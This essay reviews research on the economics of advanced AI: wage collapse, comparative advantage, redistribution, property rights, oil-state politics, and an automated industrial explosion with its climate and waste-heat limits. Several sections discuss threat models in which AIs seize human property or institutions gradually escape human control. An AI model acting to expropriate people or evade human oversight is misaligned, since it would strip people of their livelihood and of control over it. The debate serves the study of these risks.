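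More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if full automation takes 20 years, wages collapse before it is complete, and if it takes five, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but some always remain for people. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough capital to make workers scarce again. A resource in fixed supply can prevent such a recovery. When Korinek and Suh assign such a resource 10% of income and automate tasks at a steady, moderate pace, wages peak after about 10 years and then decline, even though some tasks always remain for people.

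Trammell objects to their estimate of the final wage. They start from a formula that fits today's economy and change it until capital can replace labor perfectly, but there are many ways to do this, each giving a different final wage. The simulations are therefore better evidence that wages can turn suddenly than of how low they would go.

A more recent model, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), runs only to 2030 and assumes that AI does cognitive work while people still do physical work. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in all other jobs are 34% higher, because workers such as electricians and builders become relatively scarce.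 Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so total pay is about the same as without AI, and the owners of capital receive almost all of the gain.

Wage data cannot yet settle the question. Korinek and colleagues say AI has had relatively muted effects on the labor market so far, which they consider consistent with the effects staying small but also with the early stage of a much larger change.

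### Comparative advantage and horses

Many economists reply to fears about AI with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in the early 19th century. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as each specializes in the work for which it gives up less than the other would.

Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook two meals. The robot gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up half a report. The person should cook, which leaves the robot more time for reports.

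The principle shows that there is useful work for the person, but not how much that work pays. If a robot costs $1 an hour to rent, it can cook a meal for 5 cents, so the person cannot charge more than that. She earns 10 cents an hour, or 80 cents for an eight-hour day. She can live on that if the ingredients for a day's food cost 50 cents, but not if demand for land from data centers and solar farms has made farmland so expensive that they cost $3. As Barnett argues, comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. Whether wages fall that low depends on the price of land and other scarce resources.

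Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once investors have built enough houses, tools and factories for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain overall, though those who compete most directly with the immigrants may lose. The comparison works only as long as land and other natural resources are not a serious constraint.

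Trade also has costs that Ricardo's example leaves out. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that companies may organize their work around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people cannot follow. A person involved in that work could slow it down or introduce errors. Trammell agreed that a company might then prefer not to use a human even for a tenth of a job. If working with a person costs more than her work is worth, nobody will hire her at any wage.

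Horses are the usual example of workers that machines replaced. They kept their comparative advantage when tractors and trucks arrived, since they could still pull carts. But when a horse's work no longer covered the cost of its feed and stable, owners stopped breeding replacements. Europe now has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890.

Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses has nevertheless not approached zero, because people still ride and race them. They suggest that people may similarly stay in demand for work such as childcare, sports and religious services. This is limited comfort to anyone who needs a wage. The remaining horses are well kept partly because there are few of them, whereas billions of people would have to share whatever demand for human work was left.

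Imas sees an important difference between people and horses as workers. A farmer who hired a horse cared only about getting the field plowed, but someone who hires a therapist or buys a ballet ticket may care that a human does the work. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that his hopes for human work depend on this preference being strong enough and covering enough jobs, and that economists lack the data to tell whether it meets those conditions.

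### What people will still pay people for

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas uses "relational sector" to mean the part of the economy where customers value human involvement. He includes teachers, nurses, hospitality workers and craftspeople as well as performers, and counts nearly 50 million American jobs in such fields. He expects the sector's share of spending to grow, based on what happened with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things.

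The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Learning that a print was the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-made art by 21%. This suggests that people see AI products as easy to reproduce. But an art print is an unusual purchase, so the result may be weak evidence about nursing or restaurants.

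Even a weak preference for human work could matter a great deal once everything else is plentiful. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives an example in which the first unit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much to a person as the first unit of human services. Once she has five units of the goods and one of the services, a little more of the services is worth about five times as much to her as a little more of the goods. If the supply of machine-made goods keeps growing and nothing else changes, nearly all spending eventually goes to human workers.

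Trammell doubts this will happen, partly because beaches, minerals and historical artifacts will also be scarce and will compete for the same money. Human services also take up the customer's time, so someone who could spend the evening on astonishing machine-made entertainment might skip a human concert even if it were free.

Trammell expects the preference for human work to slow the fall in labor's share of income without stopping it, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead they bought cars and smartphones, and singers still receive almost none of the world's income. AI could invent new goods faster than people ever have.

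Imas accepts that labor's share may shrink but expects it to remain substantial. He points out that today's billionaires spend heavily on handmade clothes, personal chefs and other human services. Trammell replies that this shows how people spend extra wealth when the range of goods stays the same. A rich person in medieval England also spent a lot on human services, and an American with the same buying power today spends much of it on things that didn't exist then.

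Even if Trammell is right, wages need not be low. If output grew 100-fold and people spent 1% of it on human services, workers would together earn as much as the whole economy produces today. But that income would buy less than it would today if rents had risen 63-fold, and most of it might go to a few star performers.

The money would also have to come from people who own AI, land or other capital, and they may live far from the workers who need it. Imas says his argument works best for rich countries. Countries that depend on making cheap goods for export could lose that work to machines and have few rich customers at home to pay for human services.

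## Whether property, taxes and votes protect people who no longer work

Many people already live without wages, such as retirees with pensions and savings or landlords who collect rent. If AI did all the work and output grew enormously, everyone could in principle live this way. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson expected wages to fall too low to live on. He also expected the wealth of people who own land or machine-making businesses to grow about as fast as the economy, so that even a small part of that wealth would pay for a comfortable life.

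If the economy grew 100-fold and share prices kept pace, a family with $20,000 in shares would have $2 million, but a family with no shares would gain nothing from the rise. The poorer half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth. Hanson (2016) warns in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that people without enough assets, insurance or charity "could starve".

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Ownership of technology startups is even more unequal.

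Suppose 100 households earn equal wages and ten of them own all the capital. When wages make up 60% of income, each owner household has about eight times the income of a household without capital. If output then grows 100-fold and wages fall to 6% of income, each household's wages still rise tenfold, but an owner household now has about 158 times the income of a household without capital. The other 90 households can buy far more manufactured goods, but the owners can outbid them for land.

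### Taxes and transfers

Growiec and colleagues think the only lasting way for governments to reduce this inequality is to spread the income from capital more widely. In their model, production needs physical equipment, including computer chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI. Anyone can copy AI software almost instantly, but someone has to build the chips and robots. Once AI can give all the essential instructions, hardware becomes the scarce input, and its owners' share of income rises toward 100%.

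Policies that work through wages lose their effect when people no longer work. Growiec and colleagues favor universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the machines, or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The payment would have to come from taxes on capital and rise with capital income, because a fixed $1,000 a month would buy less and less housing as rents rose.

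Even a wasteful tax could protect households' consumption if output grew enough. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that start with 70% of all consumption. Output then grows tenfold, but their share drops to 3.5%, so they consume half as much as before. If the government taxes the AI owners' consumption at 30%, loses 27% of the revenue to waste, fraud and administration, and gives the rest to the households, they consume 3.5 times as much as they did originally.

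AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper from an outline, but this result is easy to check. If output starts at 100, the households have 70. After the boom, output is 1,000, of which the households have 35 and the owners have 965. The tax raises about 290, and 211 of it reaches the households, bringing their total to 246. The government could waste 88% of the revenue and leave the households no worse off than at the start.

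A smaller boom leaves much less room for waste. If output grows by 50% and households' share of it halves, their income falls by 25% without a transfer. With the same tax and the same waste, they end up about 5% better off. Chen's model also leaves out land, so it doesn't account for any rise in rents.

Tax revenue mostly stays in the country that collects it. Growiec and colleagues point out that if foreigners own a country's AI, the effect on inequality among its people is the same as if the AI systems kept the income for themselves. Rich countries gave about $210 billion in foreign aid in 2024, or a third of 1% of their income. If their income grew 100-fold and they gave the same share, they would give $21 trillion a year, or about $5,000 for each of the world's poorest 4 billion people. That is more than many of them live on now, though it would not protect them if food and rent rose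 faster than their incomes.

Older people show that a group can live on transfers for decades if its members vote. Social Security and Medicare, the main US programs for the elderly, account for more than a third of federal spending. Younger voters accept this partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, but people who own AI companies don't expect to become unemployed workers. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage also found that extending the vote did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich. Countries taxed the rich most heavily during and after the world wars, when governments had drafted millions of ordinary people.

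### Hanson's argument from property law

Savings and transfers are worthless if the powerful stop honoring them. Hanson argues that AIs would have their own reasons to honor them. *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares people in a world of much more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. The retirees have few skills to sell, so they need neighbors who respect their property, and the neighbors' other values matter much less. If the robots use the same law among themselves as with people, Hanson expects human savings to buy a comfortable life.

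In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson explains why robots would keep to that law. If a group of AIs cancelled the pensions that people had paid for, any AI that had lent money to another AI would have to wonder whether that debt was safe. Hanson fears a "further unraveling of contract practice", and the AIs' own economy depends on that practice. He therefore wants courts to enforce retirement and inheritance contracts strictly now, so that the practice is deeply entrenched before AIs become powerful. He considers this easier than proving that every future AI will have good values.

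*The case for AI property rights* (2026) argues that the other 49 US states refrain from seizing Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in private and state wealth mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterward. The states could amend the Constitution to take it, and could win a war if Alaska resisted. The essay recommends letting AIs own property, so that they too would have something to lose.

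Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under current law, humans and AIs each do best by striking first, even though both would prefer peace. If AIs could own property and make contracts, the two sides could build trust through many small trades. But *The case for AI property rights* points out that this assumes AIs want to buy human labor. People who no longer work would have only their assets to trade.

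Hanson's hope also becomes less likely to hold as time passes. His book *The Age of Em* describes a world of brain emulations, computer copies of particular human minds that run about a thousand times as fast as the originals. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib in 2016 that many generations of emulations would pass in a single human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40% a year. That assumes about 100 generations a year, and over five years the risk would reach 92%. The risk per generation might fall as the law became more entrenched, but Hanson answered only that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantees.

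In a benign outcome, the argument has to hold for the AIs' human owners and for governments. It has some force, because a billionaire's fortune consists mostly of legal claims. But it protects everyone else only if the owners cannot take other people's property without endangering their own.

### Nomads and commoners

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* argues that AIs could rob people without starting to rob each other. Its two precedents are the farmers who displaced nomads and the English landlords who enclosed common land. In both cases, it says, people used force once the gain from more efficient land use was large enough. AIs would have much less to gain from robbing one another, because an inefficient AI can copy a better one's improvements, while a human body will always need food and space.

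The history of enclosure supports this argument, though the coercion was mostly through law. Parliament passed thousands of enclosure acts, mainly between 1750 and 1850, covering about a fifth of England. An act usually needed the support of the owners of at least three-quarters of the affected land by value. Officials then gave plots to everyone with a legal right to the commons. A laborer who had grazed a cow there by custom usually had no such right and got nothing.

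The historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", carried out under rules written by a parliament of property owners. Other historians judge it less harshly, and they still disagree about how much it raised harvests. The landlords' own titles stayed secure, and Robert Allen concluded that much of their gain was a transfer from other people. If so, enclosure could be worthwhile for them without a large gain in efficiency.

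The history of nomads is more mixed. Farmers spread across Europe from about 8,500 years ago and largely replaced hunter-gatherers there, but nobody knows how much of this was violent, and the two groups shared no property law. On the Eurasian steppe, mounted herders fought farming empires on fairly equal terms for about two thousand years. They lost most of their independence when Russia and Qing China conquered them in the 17th and 18th centuries.

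In North America, settlers and governments bought a great deal of land from Native Americans. The legal historian Stuart Banner describes deals that fell between free sale and conquest, on terms that got worse for Native Americans as their power declined. A person with savings could likewise lose them gradually through a series of bad contracts, even if no one abolished property rights.

The Cherokee are a hard case for Hanson because they had adopted many of their neighbors' institutions. They farmed, had a written constitution, and held their land under treaties with the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The army expelled them anyway in 1838, and thousands died. *The case for AI property rights* blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers out, and argues that the decision hurt the United States because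 other tribes stopped trusting American offers. But white Americans kept buying and selling land with confidence.

According to the same essay, conquerors often left much property alone. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands under British rule until 1948. The essay's clearest case of total expropriation benefiting the conquerors is Tasmania, because the Europeans arrived suddenly and the people there had no authorities to negotiate with. The essay therefore concludes that property is likely to be safest if AIs develop slowly, in many varieties, inside organizations that also include people. Its exceptions are a single AI that overtakes everyone and AIs that coordinate far better than people can.

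Hanson is probably right that owners avoid attacking property rights in general. People who no longer work are in danger from a narrower attack, on a group that owners can easily tell apart from themselves. Laborers without a legal right to the commons were such a group, and people who live on transfers could be another.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their protection without anyone deciding to attack them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. If AI does what people used to do, that need disappears, and all three may drift away from human interests.

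In the economy, people first lose their wages and then their role in decisions. A manager who competes with AI-run companies has to let AI choose suppliers and investments, because checking each choice takes too long. Companies also produce less for people who have little to spend. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that teams of humans and AI could bring about these changes before fully autonomous AI does. The economy will reward such teams if they outcompete people working alone, even if their work reflects human values less well.

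Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and citizens could refuse. A government that taxes data centers and relies on automated police has less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. It could keep holding elections while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and applied the rules. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes the end point as a state that runs effectively but gives its people no real part in governing.

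Culture changes as people copy ideas and habits from one another. An idea that made its followers too poor or sick to work tended to spread slowly, because a society needed productive members. That limit disappears when AI does the work. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and companies could tune it to hold people's attention even when that harms them.

A loss in one area makes the other two harder to defend. Poorer citizens have less money for campaigns and lawsuits, so the government listens to them less and may cut their transfers, which makes them poorer still. The government can also use AI to watch and persuade them, which makes it harder for them to organize. A reader commenting on *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, adds that even people with plenty of political influence might be persuaded to give it up.

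Kulveit argues in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that people tend to rely on a different institution to solve each problem. They expect the state to replace lost wages, democratic culture to keep the state accountable, and economic or political reforms to keep the culture healthy. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three institutions would be becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

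### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Binder (2026) says in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that rulers with oil wells can ignore their people and often do, and that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

Equatorial Guinea fits this description. Oil gave it one of the highest average incomes in Africa, yet about three-quarters of its people counted as poor in a 2006 survey. Norway's government, by contrast, has saved its oil revenue in a fund worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per resident, and uses part of the returns to pay for public services. Norway was already a stable democracy with an effective tax system when it found oil in 1969. But Venezuela had also been a democracy for four decades before it slid into autocracy and mass poverty.

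Statistical studies disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, autocracies with a lot of oil have been much less likely than other autocracies to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic.

The Gulf monarchies are a partial counterexample to the claim that governments look after only the people they need. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens free health care and schooling, charge no personal income tax and employ most working citizens in government jobs. Foreigners do most of the other work and receive far less. Benefits in these countries depend much more on citizenship than on economic usefulness.

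Oil states share their revenue with citizens partly because they fear unrest. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on wages, housing and benefits. Its rulers depended on soldiers and police officers who had families among the public and might have refused to shoot protesters. Machines might not refuse, so an automated state could find it cheaper to suppress a protest than to buy it off. Oil states have always needed human enforcers, so comparing automated states to them may understate the risk to citizens.

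Alaska shows that even in a democracy, voters do not fully control what the state pays them. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016, when oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap. The cut angered residents, most of whom had wages to fall back on, but later dividends have also usually been smaller than the original formula would give.

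### Whether everyone would lose power

The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought. He accepts that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would. If AIs own nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AIs earn wages, competition among them may drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. People with money would still decide which films and news to pay for, even if AI made all of them.

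Davidson also doubts that the heads of leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power. There may be only a few dozen of them, and if their AIs were honest, these leaders would get clear warnings and help in reaching agreements. He guesses that a world with well-aligned AI in which all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

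Part of the disagreement is about whom the AIs would obey. Kulveit doubts that a powerful AI would represent any particular person, because large companies and governments would build it and shape it to their own needs. A chief executive who tried to slow such a company down might lose the job. Defenders of this view compare future leaders to the British king, who can't spend the taxes that officials still collect in his name. Skeptics answer that kings did not lose their power peacefully, since Charles I fought a war with Parliament and was executed.

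The owners Davidson describes would also need laws that protect their property, and a government willing to enforce them. Savers already rely on such laws, but today someone who loses her savings can usually go back to work. If she could no longer earn wages, a single theft or change in the law could ruin her for good. Many people also could not easily invest in the AI boom, because founders and early investors hold much of the most valuable AI stock privately.

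One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and more evidence for its empirical claims, but credited its discussion of states that live on resource income. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios generally assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for some essential work, those people could strike.

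For most people, it makes little difference whether Davidson or Kulveit is right about the elite. A former cashier would have no more say under a few dozen human owners than under institutions that nobody controls. She might be better off under human owners, since some would probably be generous, and Chen's figures suggest that generosity would cost them little. But she would depend on their goodwill.

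Davidson thinks people can leave much of this problem for later, because a gradual loss would give them time to understand it, and they would have powerful AI to help. Waiting works only if people can still make governments act once the loss becomes obvious. *Position* (2026) recommends passing a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens. Chen suggests designing transfers in advance that would start only if an AI boom arrived. Owners might accept such a law now because it would cost them nothing until the boom, but a future government could repeal it.

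## Automated industry that doubles every year, and its effect on climate, land and animals

A factory owner who doubled the number of machines today would not have enough workers to run them. If robots could run the machines and build more robots, production could grow without waiting for more people to grow up and learn a trade. The very fast physical growth that could follow is called an industrial explosion. It could make the people it serves extremely rich, but it could also use up the land and destabilize the climate that other people and animals depend on.

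### How fast machines could copy themselves

Binder estimates the speed from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project US steel demand in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns.

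The simplest case is a single industry whose machines build more machines. Suppose every 100 machines build 80 new ones a year while 10 wear out. The stock then grows at a rate of 70% a year. Because new machines start building at once, growth compounds continuously, and the stock doubles in about a year (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate of 0.7).

With several industries, the speed also depends on the mix. Suppose a machine can either make 4 tons of steel a year or turn 2 tons of steel into one new machine. An owner with 300 machines grows fastest by putting 100 of them to work on steel and 200 on building, which yields 200 new machines a year. If 270 of them made steel, the other 30 would build only 30 machines and most of the steel would pile up. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest-growing mix and its growth rate, g. For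 many industries, the condition is:

x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

Here x lists how much each industry produces. For each unit of output, A gives the materials used up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment an industry must own. All output left after materials and replacements goes into new equipment. In the one-industry example, K is 1/0.8, or 1.25, and D is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. That leaves 0.875 of each unit of output for new equipment, so the growth rate g is 0.875/1.25, or 0.7.

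Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output about once a year. Data for other rich countries give similar results. The calculation treats robots and computer chips as more equipment to build, and even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely slow growth. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Allowing for the time needed to construct buildings lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

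The speed comes mainly from reinvestment. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces what has worn out. An economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services people received from it.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then take over, doubling about once a year with today's physical technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last estimate is much more speculative because it relies on comparisons with living things and on past trends in manufacturing costs.

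### The first few years

An economy cannot start growing at the maximum rate, because it has the wrong mix of industries. The United States has many houses, shops and hospitals but makes few machine tools. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, a longer write-up of Binder's work, calculates how quickly the mix could change if people kept consuming as much as they do now. In this scenario, machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, because they are already large and power plants need a lot of equipment.

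| Years until utilities produce | 2 times as much | 4 times as much | 8 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment runs for today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Equipment runs around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out construction delays. If the delay averages half a year, half of output is reinvested and equipment runs around the clock, electricity first doubles in a little over four years, then doubles again in a little over two more.

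The American war effort of the 1940s followed the same pattern. US factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling output four times in four years, while electricity generation rose by only a little more than half. China took about six years to double its electricity generation in the early 2000s, so doubling it in four years would be faster than the best recent example, but not by a huge margin.

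The calculation assumes a planner who always picks the best investments, which no real economy has. But slow investors would delay the boom less than one might expect. In a simplified version of the model, investing just 0.1% of national income each year in self-copying factories still doubles total output in about 12 years.

The boom would crowd people out from the start. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Someone who wanted to build a house would be outbid, like a phone maker in 2026. But factories might hire more people for a while.

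The fastest-growing economy also makes few things that people can use, because its main products are metals, machinery, energy and more factories. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Whether and how soon people reached that standard would depend on when the owners switched from building factories to building homes for other people.

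### Why many economists expect much less

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu gives a much lower estimate. He takes about 20% of US work to be exposed to AI and assumes that companies could profitably automate just under a quarter of that, or 4.6% of all work, within ten years. If AI cuts the cost of this work by about 14.4%, productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%, over the whole decade. Extra investment brings the gain in national income to around 1%.

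Binder replies that such estimates in effect freeze AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. That assumption has held up poorly, since researchers at the leading AI companies have already largely stopped writing their own code. But both could be right, because Acemoglu was forecasting a particular decade, while Binder asks what would happen if machines could do all physical and mental work. Grilo (2026) makes a related point in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, arguing that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

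Economists also warn that the tasks machines cannot do will limit growth in the rest of the economy. A string quartet still needs four players however productive factories become, so concerts become expensive compared with cars. Binder accepts this but points out that making steel does not require concerts. If people still had to do one industrial task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This holds only if those workers can learn the task, and former truck drivers would be little help if it were repairing the machines that print computer chips.

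The time needed to build chip factories is another serious reason to doubt that automated industry could double every year. Chips make up a small part of the cost of an automated economy, but a company can't get a factory ten times sooner by paying ten times as much. These delays would probably slow the early doublings more than the later ones, because a growing economy could build many chip factories at once.

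Consumers might not want so much output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. If the owners of industry wanted only comfort, growth might slow once most people had plenty. But they might keep reinvesting because they feared their rivals or wanted weapons or monuments, and none of these motives has a natural limit.

### Whether states could hold it back

Binder thinks regulation would delay an industrial explosion but probably not prevent it. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries gave them up, they would have to stop every other country from using them. The argument also appears in Forethought's interview summary *How fast is post AGI growth*, which covers why competition makes low growth unstable.

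To illustrate the pressure, suppose a country with 1% of the world's output doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year. After seven years, it would produce more than all other countries combined. The slow start would add a few years.

States have nevertheless held back profitable technologies before. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023, and Japan shut down all of its reactors after the Fukushima accident, though it later restarted some. France kept its reactors, which supply around two-thirds of its electricity, but its economy did not grow faster than Germany's as a result. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that this was because nuclear electricity was at best somewhat cheaper and France could not ship it to the whole world. No country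 lost a war for lack of civilian reactors, either. An automated economy, by contrast, could export its products anywhere and use its factories to make weapons.

Shulman makes a similar argument about genetically modified crops. Farmers in the European Union grow very few of them, and Europe has lost little by its caution. It also imports large amounts of modified soybeans to feed its livestock, so its rules partly moved the crop to Brazil and the United States. Rules against robot factories could likewise move them to other countries.

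Restraint was weaker where a technology gave a decisive military advantage. The major powers either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them. Still, only nine countries have them today, although President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Most governments signed a treaty not to build them, and the countries that already had them pressured the rest not to build their own.

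Japan's experience supports Binder. Its rulers closed the country to most foreign trade for over two centuries, starting in the 1630s. Japan missed the early industrial revolution, and in 1853 American warships arrived to demand that it open its ports. Britain's campaign against the slave trade is a better precedent for restraint, although it concerned a trade and not a technology. Britain banned its own highly profitable trade in 1807 and then sent its navy to stop other countries' ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that this cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for about 60 years. Britain could afford that partly because it had the dominant navy and little fear of being overtaken.

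Binder is therefore probably right that no single country could hold back an industrial explosion for long by abstaining. The argument that an agreement among the great powers would also fail is weaker. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a small country that welcomed robots could not quickly replace it. Thousands of new power plants would also be visible to satellites. If the first doubling of electricity production takes about four years, governments would have some time to react, but they would have to act before the leader had pulled far ahead.

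Shulman has "reasonable hope" that governments would avoid the maximum speed. He thinks they might accept an economy that doubles every year instead of every month. But he notes that people who want to race can also appeal to safety, by arguing that it would be frightening if another country went faster. He is more doubtful that governments would give up most of the growth, especially if voters knew it could soon cure the diseases that were killing them.

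### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide would become a problem long before growth reached any physical limit. Burning fossil fuels emits about 38 billion tons of it a year, and each trillion tons warms the Earth by about 0.45 °C. If energy use grew eightfold with the same mix of fuels, emissions would reach about 300 billion tons a year, enough to add 0.14 °C of warming every year. Given the build-out times above, emissions could reach that level within five to eight years.

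A shortage of fossil fuels would not prevent this. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but Binder expects that coal and natural gas could last much longer. Without coal and gas, the economy would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. At today's costs, supplying the same energy this way would take more equipment, so output would double closer to every two years than every year.

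After six years at those rates, a clean economy would have grown 8-fold and a dirty one 64-fold. This makes the problem of restraint harder, because a country that burns coal gets all of the extra growth but shares the warming with everyone. Cheaper solar panels and batteries would narrow the gap, and their prices have fallen steeply for decades.

A very large economy could also remove its carbon dioxide from the air. Machines that do this need very roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours per ton, so removing a year of today's emissions would take more than 40% of the energy people now use in a year. An economy with 64 times as much energy would need less than 1% of its supply to remove the same amount. But people and animals would have to live through the warming first, and removing the carbon dioxide would not restore a melted ice sheet or an extinct species.

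### Waste heat

Even perfectly clean machines give off heat, because nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts human energy use at about 633 exajoules a year, or an average of 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and the sunlight the Earth absorbs at about 121,000 terawatts. Human heat is thus less than 0.02% of what the Sun supplies. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) reports that human heat averages about 0.04 watts per square meter across the planet, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

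If energy use doubled every year, it would grow from 20 terawatts to about 1,300 in six years, which is just over 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. At 2% a year, close to the historical rate, the same growth would take about two centuries.

To stay in balance, the Earth has to radiate as much energy as it takes in. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so radiating 1% more requires a temperature about 0.25% higher. The Earth radiates to space like an object at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C, and 0.25% of that is about 0.6 °C. Balbi and Lingam apply the percentage to the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin, and get 0.7 °C.

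Feedbacks would probably increase the warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. One percent of absorbed sunlight is about 2.4 watts per square meter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square meter and probably warms the Earth by around 3 °C in the long run. In proportion, the machines' heat would eventually cause nearly 2 °C of warming.

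Three more doublings would bring the heat to 8.5% of absorbed sunlight and the warming to between 5 and 6 °C, before counting feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam cite ecological models in which rapid warming of about 6 °C could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. An economy that doubled yearly could go from producing barely noticeable heat to causing mass extinction in less time than it now takes to plan and build many nuclear power plants.

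Reaching the 1% mark would take more than six years, because energy use would double slowly at first. If electricity followed the build-out times in the table and each later doubling took a year or slightly longer, a 64-fold increase would take about 8 to 12 years. If each doubling after the first took two years, it would take about 14. These estimates are for the United States, which uses about a sixth of the world's energy. Even if no other country took part, American machines alone would need fewer than three more doublings to reach the 1% mark.

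Nachtrieb and Smith consider slower growth, of 15% a year, and find that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. That figure applies the recent growth rate of data centers to all human energy use from today, although data centers account for only a small part of that use. The two, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, conclude that the next step is to collect solar energy in space. Their arithmetic is sound, but people would stop building power plants before the surface got that hot.

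Machines stop producing waste heat when they are switched off, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The oceans would still take a long time to cool, so the loss is only partly reversible, and only if someone can make the owners switch the machines off. Each owner keeps the output of an additional factory but bears only a tiny part of the warming it causes, so limiting heat would require the same kind of agreement as limiting growth.

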